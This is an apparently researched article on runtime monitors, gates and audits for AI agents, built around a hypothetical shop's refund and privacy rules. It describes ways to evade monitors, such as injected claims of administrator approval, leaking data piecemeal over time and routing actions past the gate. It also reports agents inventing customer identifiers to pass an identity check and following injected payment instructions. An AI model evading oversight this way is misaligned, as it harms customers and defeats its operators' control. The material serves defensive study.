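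Detectors for agents can narrow the problem by learning what is normal for each type of task. *TraceAegis* (2025) distinguishes calls in the wrong order from calls that don't fit together in meaning. At the shop, a refund before any lookup would be in the wrong order, while looking up one customer's order and then refunding another's would be a mismatch in meaning. According to Zavrak, TraceAegis scored above 0.94 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms (1 is perfect), but it needed labelled templates for each scenario. Zavrak also cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial traces and flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

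*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models also struggled to tell faulty agent runs from normal ones, while a model trained for the task did better. The faulty runs came from altering correct ones, so the results may not apply to faults that nobody anticipated.

The shop has an extra difficulty, because it may want the agent's most unusual behaviour. The day after a storm, the agent might refund postage on 300 orders with a script it has never used before. An anomaly detector should flag this, and a person could approve it in a minute. But the detector would probably miss a refund that takes a customer just over the daily limit, because it looks like hundreds of others.

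Misconduct spread over time is harder to catch. If somebody tricked the agent into emailing out one customer's details a day, each time to a different address, the emails would not trigger a signature for bulk theft. An anomaly detector would probably miss them too, because each trace would contain one lookup and one email, like most other traces that day.

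## What can a runtime monitor guarantee in principle?

A shop that cannot predict what its agent will do can still check each action just before it takes effect. By then, much of the information an inspector lacked before release is available. To enforce R1, the daily limit of 500 euros per customer, the gate only has to add the proposed amount to the customer's total for the day and compare the result with the limit. The check does not depend on what the agent might do tomorrow, what it would have done for another customer, or how the model arrived at the proposal.

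### An automaton for the refund limit

Schneider described monitors of this kind as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and rules for moving between them as a program runs. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and, before each step, checks whether the automaton has a rule for that step in its current state. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to its next state; otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

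If every refund were exactly 200 euros, the automaton for one customer on one day would look like this:

```
        refund           refund
 (0) -----------> (200) -----------> (400)
```

Each state is the total refunded so far. Reading an order or sending an email doesn't change the state. The last state has no outgoing arrow for a refund, because a third refund would bring the total to 600 euros.

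Real refunds vary in size, so drawing every state is impractical. Schneider's alternative is to use variables and conditions, which for R1 gives:

```
spent[c, d] starts at 0 for every customer c and day d

refund of v euros to c on day d, if spent[c, d] + v <= 500:
    allow it and add v to spent[c, d]
any other refund:
    block it
any other action:
    allow it
```

This gate blocks the refund for the broken kettle, which would take the customer's total to 530 euros. Schneider's monitors would end the program at this point, but the gate refuses only that action and lets the agent continue. Schneider notes that letting monitors do this too does not change which rules they can enforce.

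The gate's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the stored totals and every payment reaches the automaton as a refund. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. At the shop, store credit or a cancelled charge might have the same effect as a refund.

Gates for safety properties are easy to combine, because blocking an action can't break a rule that only forbids events. If the shop puts a gate for R2 behind the gate for R1, the actions that pass through both gates comply with both rules.

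### Why no gate can enforce R3

R3 requires the agent to eventually answer every request. Suppose a customer writes, and the agent looks up one order after another without replying. No single lookup violates R3, because the agent could still reply straight afterwards, even after a thousand lookups. A gate that never blocks a compliant agent therefore has to let this one continue for ever. Blocking would not help the customer anyway, since a gate can only prevent actions and she is waiting for one.

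Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. An automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still stop altogether. The shop could likewise block everything except an answer to the oldest request, and the agent might then produce nothing.

A 48-hour deadline turns R3 into a safety property, but a gate still cannot enforce it, because the time runs out even if the monitor stops the agent. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in steps, such as no more than 20 other actions before the answer, because stopping the agent also stops the count. Such a limit would be of little use to the customer, though. The shop needs a mechanism that acts on its own, such as a timer that passes the request to a member of staff after 47 hours.

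### What each method can enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis and program rewriting. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before anyone uses it. Their definition includes test runs, provided a verdict always comes in finite time. Program rewriting changes a program before it runs so that it can no longer break the rule being enforced.

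| Method | Rules it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | An algorithm can decide compliance for every program | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Every violation becomes detectable in finite time, while the monitor can still prevent it | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Rewriting | An algorithm can make every program comply without changing the behaviour of those that already do | The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist |

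Apart from the useless rule that rejects all programs, a monitor can enforce every rule that static analysis can, and a rewriter can enforce every rule that a monitor can. This is because a monitor can run the static analysis as soon as the program starts, and a rewriter can build a monitor into the program.

In the disk example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever write to that part of the disk. A monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it waits until the program is about to write there. R1 belongs in the same row of the table.

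A monitor must also be able to intervene at the right moment, a requirement that earlier theory had overlooked. Hamlen and colleagues describe a program that signals it has finished with a resource, which a service then lends to another program. The first program must never use the resource again. If the monitor cannot take the resource back, it has to intervene when the program sends the signal. It would then need to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. If the program does use it again, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it. The shop would face the same problem if its agent gave a payment key to an outside firm. A gate could block the handover, but it could not control the firm's payments afterwards.

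No monitor can enforce the secret-file policy, because compliance depends on a comparison between two runs, one with the file and one without. A rewriter can avoid the comparison by removing the file from every directory listing that the program receives. This prevents a program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behaviour of a program that would have ignored it.

The broader reading of R2, which requires that nobody can infer from the agent's messages that a customer is in debt, has the same structure. The shop can delete the debt field from every record before the model receives it, so the agent's wording cannot depend on that field. This protection fails if the debt also appears somewhere else, such as in an old email, and the shop can't use it if the agent needs the information for its work.

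These classes show what is possible, but the best choice in practice may be different. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a static check does not slow the program down and finds the problem before the program runs. A monitor may intervene only after some of the work is done. At the shop, the agent might already have cancelled an order when the gate blocks the refund, and somebody then has to sort it out.

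### Holding an action back

Some monitors can do more than allow or block actions. An *edit automaton* can also hold an action back, release it later or insert one of its own. Like R3, the rule that a confirmation email eventually follows every refund is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each refund until the agent writes the confirmation and then releasing both, so a refund is never issued if the agent doesn't write one.

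Edit automata that can delay actions without limit can enforce the *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far complies at infinitely many points. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a gate in front of an agent's tools cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation email must follow a refund. The gate has to allow or refuse the refund when the agent proposes it. Refusing would obstruct a compliant agent that was about to send the email. If the gate allows the refund and no email follows, it cannot recover the money.

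Ray attributes the loss of power to irreversible actions, but the need to decide at once matters just as much. A shop could hold a refund in a queue for an hour even if the payment is final once made. But an agent normally waits for the result of one call before it writes the next, so it would have to confirm a refund that had not yet happened. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent a single tool that makes the payment and sends the confirmation, so that the model cannot do one without the other.

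### A gate with perfect information

Ray's main theorem about gates assumes that the gate always receives correct answers to certain factual questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. A gate is sound if it never lets the rule be broken. It is *transparent*, the equivalent of completeness for a gate, if it never blocks or changes an action in a compliant run. The theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise, using those answers, which histories the rule permits.

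One half of the proof is to construct a gate that tracks the history and blocks any action that would make the history a forbidden one. Every run that violates a safety property contains such an action and no compliant run does, so the gate stops every violation without blocking a compliant run.

The other half generalises the argument about R3. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could have continued into a compliant one. At each step, the history matches that of some compliant run, so transparency forces the gate to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole violating run and is not sound, and making its decisions random does not help.

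For R1, Ray's design needs a counter for each customer and day, plus a trusted clock. He also considers gates that can replace an action, for example by paying 150 euros instead of 180. Replacing actions does not make any more rules enforceable, though it can make a mistaken intervention less harmful. Referring a doubtful case to a person has the same effect if that person never approves a violation, but Ray proves nothing about people who make mistakes.

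The shop may want to check whether a rule can ever block anything, since a badly written one might not. This question is also undecidable if rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every such rule. The gate can still enforce each of these rules one action at a time. Ray proves that an algorithm can always find the answer for a simpler language, in which counters only go up, each comparison is with a fixed number, and one customer's counter never affects another's. R1 fits within these limits.

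### When the judge makes mistakes

For R2, the gate needs a fallible *judge*, usually another language model, to decide whether an email contains personal data. Suppose the judge scores each email by how much it looks like a violation, and the gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

Ray illustrates the trade-off with an artificial judge. Its scores for compliant actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those for violations follow one with mean 2.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. From these distributions one can calculate the false blocks for any chosen miss rate:

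| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 19.6% |
| 1% | 43.1% |

The information available to a gate sets an exact lower limit on its false-block rate at each miss rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a gate reaches this limit if it divides the probability of seeing that information given a violation by the probability of seeing it given a compliant action, and blocks when the ratio is high enough. A better model may get closer to the limit, but no prompt or vote among several models can beat it using the same information.

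Additional information can lower the limit if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the agent proposed the same action, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A judge that receives only the action has to guess. When the sources were included, a model with 7 billion weights gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs, while a model with half a billion weights gave equal scores in all 123.

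Even a small miss rate adds up if an attacker can keep trying. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets past it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often.

### Most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are violations, and the gate has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%. Ray's artificial judge is far less accurate than this. The gate catches 95 violations and misses five. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 compliant actions, which is 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 blocks (0.94%) are correct.

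As with the skill scanners, the cause is that violations are rare, and catching more of them would hardly help. Even if the gate caught all 100, under 1% of its blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how many actions the gate blocks and how much trouble each block causes. At three actions per customer and 2,000 customers a day, the shop's agent would take about 167 days to reach a million actions. The gate would block about 60 actions a day, and about one block every two days would be correct. At a minute per block, one employee could review them in an hour, if the employee stayed attentive through so many false ones. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would need about 170 hours of review every day.

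The gate for R1 avoids the problem if its records are right. It then makes no errors, so every block is correct however rare violations are.

### Choosing a threshold from examples

The shop will not know the exact distribution of its judge's scores, but it can still choose a threshold with a guarantee by using *conformal calibration*, which Ray adapts to gates. The shop collects n known violations and has the judge score them. To keep the miss rate at or below a target τ, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down.

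With 99 examples and a target of 5%, k is 5. Suppose a new violation resembles the examples in the sense that any order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score then has an equal chance of taking each of the 100 places. The gate misses the violation only if that score is among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%, regardless of how good the judge is.

The guarantee is an average over the sets of examples the shop might have collected, so the threshold from one unlucky set can do worse than the target. It also puts no limit on false blocks. With fewer than 19 examples and a target of 5%, k is zero and the gate has to block everything. That happened with all 23 judges in one of Ray's tests, where each calibration set contained only half of 35 violations.

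A run with many actions requires more examples. The simplest way to keep the risk at 5% over 20 actions is to allow 0.25% for each action, which takes at least 399 examples. The shop can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole runs instead of single actions, but then the new runs as a whole must resemble the old ones.

An attacker has a strong incentive to make violations that don't resemble the examples. Ray added a short text to the judges' input stating that an administrator had already approved the action, but left the action itself unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

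Ray proves that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η, the risk over a run of H actions is at most δ + Hη, where δ is the risk the shop calibrated for. With δ = 5%, H = 20 and η = 20%, the bound is 405%, which is more than 100% and so sets no limit on the risk. The shop could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only if it had established that η is below δ/H, here 0.25%. Testing attacks cannot establish this, because a stronger one may exist. Ordinary changes can also undermine the guarantee, for instance if the shop starts serving customers in a language the examples did not include.

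### What the agent does after a block

The shop might estimate a gate's performance by applying it to old records from an agent that ran without one, but these records do not show how the agent responds to being blocked. If the gate blocks an email, the agent may tell the customer that it can't help, or it may rephrase the address until the judge no longer recognises it.

Ray proves that no analysis of ungated records can make up for this. He constructs two systems that behave identically as long as nothing blocks them, so their ungated records are the same. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems to exclude all risk. After that, the first system is harmless, but the second makes a new proposal that may be a violation, so the gate has to block again. If half of these proposals are compliant, the gate stops an average of 0.5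 compliant actions per run in the first system and 1 in the second.

A gate can do better if it takes its own earlier blocks into account. In another of Ray's small models, a blocked agent tries once more, and the judge always gives the retry the same low score. But the retry is a violation in 60% of cases if the blocked proposal had a high score, and in 2% if it had a low one. To keep the risk of a violation to 5% per run, a gate that uses the full history blocks an average of 0.55 compliant actions. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one that applies a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

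Ray also ran a real agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with the gate in five. Chance differences between runs might account for some of the five. Still, the shop should measure its gate's error rates with the gate switched on.

### Harm made of permitted actions

A run can break R1 through refunds that each look normal, and the gate's counters solve that problem. Li and colleagues give a more complicated case, based on a recorded run, in which an agent processed video from a car to mark the moving objects. The agent first estimated how the camera moved, then used the estimate to work out what else was moving. The rules required it to validate the estimate before another step used it, but it skipped the validation. It later ran a format check on the finished result, which passed. If the estimate was wrong, the car's planning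 software could treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

A gate that examines one call at a time would allow all of these calls. Li and colleagues' monitor compares each proposed call with the whole trace so far. It tracks the estimate as the same object across calls, finds no record that it was validated, and blocks the step that would use it. The format check does not count because it applied to a different object.

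The monitor can do this only because somebody wrote the rule. If one person opens ten accounts at the shop and collects 500 euros on each, every counter stays within its limit and R1 is not violated. The shop-wide limit of 3,000 euros a day would stop the payments after the sixth account, although it was not designed for this fraud.

For R2, the agent might put a customer's street in one email and the house number in another. A judge that reads each email separately could pass both, but it could detect the combination if it also received the earlier emails. Li and colleagues add that their monitor cannot check what a script computes internally, because those computations never appear as tool calls. A script could therefore assemble the full address unobserved. But if the harness routes all mail through the gate, the judge still receives the finished email before it leaves the shop.

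## How well do runtime monitors work on AI agents?

Companies usually write their rules for staff as prose, but a runtime monitor needs them in a form it can apply to a tool call. Some developers turn the rules into fixed conditions that a gate tests before each call. Others write them as logical formulas, which a solver checks against the whole trace so far. Still others give the prose to another language model to judge each action. In tests, all three stopped many violations, but each also missed some and blocked legitimate work.

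### From a written policy to a gate

A language model can translate a policy into rules, but any mistake in the translation affects every customer. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that checks the translated rules before a gate uses them. The program first splits the policy into clauses. A model then matches each clause with a condition from a fixed list prepared by a person, and names the tools it applies to. The program keeps a rule only if at least three of five attempts produce it.

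The program also checks the rules without running them. It needs only the rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and two tables showing which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition uses. For example, one shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The program found the loop and exempted those two tools.

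Mistakes like this were common. In an airline's policy, 29 of the 79 candidate rules had structural defects. The program repaired or rejected these, merged duplicates and dropped unstable results, which left only ten rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. The program checks for most defects one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools.

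Static checks also cannot show that a rule means the same as the original sentence. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and this rule passed every static check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over records of an agent that ran without a gate. In successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to a given tool in successful runs, so it did not flag an airline rule that wrongly refused some cabin upgrades.

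### What the gate stopped

Yu and colleagues tested the ten airline rules in a benchmark with simulated customers, where the tools carry out most well-formed requests even if the policy forbids them. Over 250 runs without the gate, an agent based on the model Llama-3.3-70B made 413 calls that change records, and 359 of these (86.9%) broke the policy. With the gate, it made 28 such calls, and 2 of them (7.1%) broke the policy. The gate refused another 250 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.1% is wide, from 2.0% to 22.6%, because there were only 28 calls. Yu and colleagues counted violations using 16 handwritten rules that were separate from the gate's.

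These percentages understate the effect, because the agent also changed records far less often with the gate. Violations fell from 1.44 per run to 0.01. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of the 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 changes with the gate, so at least 89 of those 117 runs changed nothing. In these runs the right response was to leave the booking alone, and the gate could help just by blocking changes. The higher completion rate is therefore weaker evidence that a gated agent will make the changes it should.

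A retail test with a smaller model, Gemma, partly addresses this concern. The agent made almost as many changes with the gate (582) as without it (611). The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and task success did not change significantly. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses that the gate's rules did not cover. The gate gives no warning when the model has failed to turn a clause into a rule.

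### Good gates and bad gates

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for the same airline benchmark. One gate checked whether the customer was entitled to cancel, and another checked baggage charges. The other two blocked changes to the number of passengers and to records the agent had not read. Without the gates, 78% of an agent's failures left wrong data in the airline's records and produced no error message. Together, the gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second, larger set of runs gave almost the same gain.

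Reddy and colleagues then compared the gates' decisions with the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage gate was also a short piece of ordinary code, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42, since a mistake in a fixed rule recurs each time the code applies it.

The paper concludes that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement, but its other evidence supports this only partly. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a set of five, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it. They also tested the gates on the tasks they had written them for, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks.

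The cancellation gate was most useful against a simulated customer who lied to get a refund on a booking that did not qualify. Agents with the gates handled this case correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate read the booking itself, so the customer's lie did not affect its decision. In another task, the agent kept proposing calls that the gates refused, and it failed all five runs.

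Reddy and colleagues designed the gates to *fail open*, so if a gate's code crashes, the harness carries out the call anyway. This keeps a bug from stopping the service, but a shop would probably want a broken refund gate to stop all refunds until someone repaired it. The gates brought no benefit in a retail test whose tools already refused forbidden calls, so a shop that controls its refund tool can build R1, the daily refund limit, into the tool itself.

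### Rules about the whole run

A gate can enforce a rule about earlier actions if somebody writes code to keep track of them, as the R1 gate does with its running totals. VIGIL, the monitor that Li and colleagues applied to the car video, has a general method for such rules, such as one requiring the shop's agent to look up an order before refunding it. VIGIL converts each tool call into a record of the action, its named arguments and its result. A language model translates the written policy into a small formal language, using only names that occur in the run.

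The final decision comes from a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If the agent has looked up order 7130 but proposes a refund for order 7131, the rule requires an earlier lookup of 7131. The trace contains none, so the rule and the facts contradict each other. The monitor blocks the refund and identifies it as the call that broke the rule.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other monitors on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a policy. The first, AgentSpec, uses rules that each have a trigger and conditions. The second, Progent, uses lists of permitted calls. The third was a Claude model that read each whole run and judged it.

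| Monitor | What it decides on | Violating runs missed (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Whole trace, with a solver | 3 | 8 |
| Claude as judge | Whole trace, as text | 24 | 5 |
| Progent | Proposed call | 32 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | Proposed call | 38 | 12 |

This set of runs probably favours VIGIL, because many violations depend on the order of several calls. On two public benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL beat the next-best monitor by less than half a point on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. The same monitor can also perform very differently across tests. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents in its developers' evaluation, but it caught fewer than half of the violating runs in this set.

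VIGIL made errors both in checking actions and in translating rules. It cannot inspect the contents of scripts, so it missed one that made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without checking the copy. In one false alarm, it flagged the agent for moving a single appointment because the translating model had left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk calendar changes.

The Claude judge missed a third of the violations even with access to the whole trace. Yu and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they used another Claude model to check decisions on their airline and retail tasks. It disagreed with the handwritten rules in 77 cases, mostly over how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. But in 30 cases the model got the facts wrong. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier fell outside a 24-hour cancellation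 period. The handwritten rules had missed a violation in only three of the 77 cases.

### How long the checks take

The gate that Yu and colleagues built takes about 3 microseconds per decision. They also built a model-based monitor, which read the conversation before each change to the airline's records. Task success did not differ significantly between the two, but the average run took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 37.1 seconds with the model-based monitor, which is 74% longer.

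VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per run on average and spends 4.05 of them translating the policy. The shop could save most of this time by storing and reusing the translated rules. The solver's check takes 0.27 seconds. If every call needed a check, a run of 300 calls would take 81 seconds longer. A customer waiting for an email would hardly notice the delay, but a programmer watching an agent might.

Few developers publish figures like these. Dantas and colleagues compared the overheads reported for six enforcement systems, and only AgentSpec's included a scale, milliseconds per rule. None of the studies in their survey reported how much enforcement lengthened a whole task. Speed is therefore a poor basis for choosing between most of these systems, although reading a few fields is nearly always faster than running a second language model.

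### Legitimate work that monitors block

Yu and colleagues also tested their gates against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a document or message the agent reads. Without a gate, attacks on an agent that used the messaging service Slack succeeded 70.5% of the time. With the gate, none succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

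The gate's rules let the agent contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. But employees often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent gets the article's address from the colleague's message. An attacker's address reaches the agent in the same way, so the rules block both addresses. In a travel-booking test, where users more often named what they wanted, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 75% to 70%.

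A rule that blocks less legitimate work may also let an attacker do more. In the banking test, the agent could pay anyone the user had named or already paid. It never paid the attacker's account, but in 11 of 140 test runs with Llama, it followed injected instructions and sent money to people the user had paid in the past. In one of these runs, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent 40,000 dollars in four instalments.

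Blocking individual actions can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In a study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor stopped them, they invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, then kept trying others. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain because it comes from one study of two open models in one kind of work. The airline tests suggested the opposite, but refusing was the right answer in many of those tasks.

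A monitor can avoid some of these dead ends by steering the agent towards a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues mention Agent-C, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that it can only write calls that follow the rules. In the developers' tests, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. This method requires control over how the model generates text, which the shop may not have if it rents a model from another company.

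### What passes the monitor

Even a perfect monitor cannot stop an action that never reaches it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measures how many of an agent's actions a monitor checks. It identifies 15 kinds of path by which an agent can affect the outside world, such as calling a tool on another server or starting a program on its own machine. It also defines eight monitoring arrangements, ranging from no monitor, through a gateway between the harness and its tools, to a monitor in the operating system's kernel.

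Toyoda and colleagues made an agent's harness perform 15 fixed actions without a language model, so that every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, because the monitor's own log cannot show actions that the monitor missed. They compared the sensor's records with the log and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

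The actions covered four of the 15 paths, and the results for these matched the predictions. Each monitor checked only the actions that passed the point where it was placed. The predictions for the other 11 paths come from analysing the designs and still need testing.

A monitor placed where more actions pass may have less information about each. A gateway receives the whole refund call, with the customer's number and the amount, but only if the agent sends the call through it. The kernel handles almost everything a program does to files or the network. A monitor there can record that a program opened a file or contacted a server, but not which tool the agent was using or how much it was refunding. Its records also include the activity of unrelated programs. The kernel-level product in the test checked only 7 of the 15 actions, because it intercepts only certain kinds of event.

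Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining monitors at different levels. The shop could check amounts and customer numbers in the payment system, which every refund has to pass through, and use a kernel monitor to detect scripts that contact unfamiliar servers. In the experiment, each measured run began only after the monitor had blocked a forbidden action, because a monitor can be running without enforcing anything. The shop could likewise attempt a forbidden refund with a test account each morning.

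Toyoda and colleagues measured only whether a monitor checks an action, not whether its decision is correct. The baggage gate in the airline study would have scored well on this measure, even though nearly all of its blocks were wrong.

### How developers monitor their own agents

Some AI companies use language models to monitor agents doing real work, where nobody can write a rule for every possible mistake. OpenAI's monitor reads the records of the company's internal coding agents and, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, covered tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered its highest alert level, which is for rare and severe misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system.

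An alert rate of well under one in 10,000 is low enough for people to review each alert. It doesn't measure how often the agents misbehave, because the monitor may have missed cases and some alerts may have been false. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could catch everything they report and still miss misconduct that is hard for people to see.

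Anthropic uses a model to decide whether actions can go ahead in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the 3% alone does not prove inattention. But 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, so users in those sessions don't review individual actions at all.

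In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of the decisions about whether to allow an action. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

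A later test that deliberately varied the requests gave a far worse result. It covered four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old project branches or restarting a service, and some requests left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system let through 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the third tier of checks, where the system still missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far.

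Another Claude model labelled these actions and people checked its work, but when a request is vague, the right label is partly a matter of opinion. Still, the difference between 17% and 81% shows how much a miss rate depends on the test cases. A shop considering such a gate should test it on its own customers' requests, including the vague ones.

Model-based monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. The R1 gate needs only a customer number, an amount and the day's earlier refunds. A model that judges whether a reply is appropriate has to read the customer's messages, which may mention debts, illnesses or a new address. If another company hosts that model, the shop sends that company the kind of data that R2 is meant to protect. The monitor's records are another copy of the data, which the shop has to secure and decide when to delete.

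Another limitation of OpenAI's monitor is that it reviews a run after the agent has acted, although the company hopes to make it fast enough to check actions beforehand. Late review can still stop an agent from repeating a mistake. If a shop's faulty agent emailed a different customer's details to a stranger every minute, and the shop reacted to an alert after half an hour, about 30 customers would be affected instead of hundreds. The shop might recover a mistaken refund from a customer it knows, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address that a stranger has already read.

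## What should an audit certify, and when does it expire?

Suppose an auditor approves the shop's agent. A month later the shop switches to a newer model, adds a tool that issues store credit and rewrites part of the prompt. Whether the approval is still valid depends on what the auditor found, because each finding relied on only some parts of the system.

The audit might contain four findings: that the agent's permissions give it no route to the shop's own bank account, that the refund gate enforces R1, that the agent broke no rule in 3,000 test runs, and that the model judging emails for R2 misses at most 5% of violations at its current threshold. The table shows how long each finding would stay valid. "Recheck" means the answer depends on the size of the change.

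| Change | Permission result | Verified refund gate | Test result | Email judge's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stands | Stands | Lapses | Lapses |
| Reworded prompt | Stands | Stands | Lapses | Recheck |
| New tool | Lapses | Lapses if the tool can pay | Lapses | Recheck |
| Growing memory | Stands if it holds no keys | Stands | Recheck | Recheck |
| New data source | Stands if it holds no keys | Stands unless the gate reads it | Lapses | Recheck |
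| New harness code | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Recheck |

The proof about the refund gate doesn't depend on the model, so a new model can't invalidate it. The store-credit tool can invalidate it if credit counts as a refund and the tool bypasses the gate. The judge's 5% guarantee holds only for violations that resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and a new model may word its emails differently. The finding about the judge can therefore lapse even if nobody has changed the judge.

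An auditor could attach to each finding a list of the system components it depends on, with a version number or cryptographic hash for each. Before an update goes live, a program could compare these lists with the new system and report which findings have lapsed. The shop would then repeat only the checks behind those findings.

Some parts don't fit on such a list. The agent's memory changes with every conversation, so testers would have to test it with a range of memories and state which ones they covered. The shop also can't compute a hash of a model it rents. It can ask for a named version, but it has to trust that the name always refers to the same weights, and the supplier may retire that version on a date the shop didn't choose.

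A test result can also go out of date while the agent stays the same, for instance when customers discover a new fraud. Mirto and colleagues recommend updating the evidence after deployment, but only 14 of the 262 papers in their survey mainly concern validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. Real use provides new evidence. By the 3/n rule, however, a month without failures still allows for about three in the next month, and this estimate holds only if the shop keeps the same version.

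### Rules that allow for change

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, but not the work of an ordinary refund agent. Providers carry out most of these assessments themselves. Certificates from outside bodies last at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products such as machinery, unless the body renews them.

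A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment sooner. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The hiring agent would probably need a new assessment if its provider made an unplanned change of model and the new model might rank applicants less accurately. A memory that grows as the provider described in advance probably would not count as a substantial modification. The Act doesn't address each component of an agent, so providers will have to argue many cases individually.

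The Act also requires evidence from systems in use. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lives, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Six months is short compared with a four-year certificate, so an auditor who finds a fault in the third year may have no records that show when it began.

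None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028.

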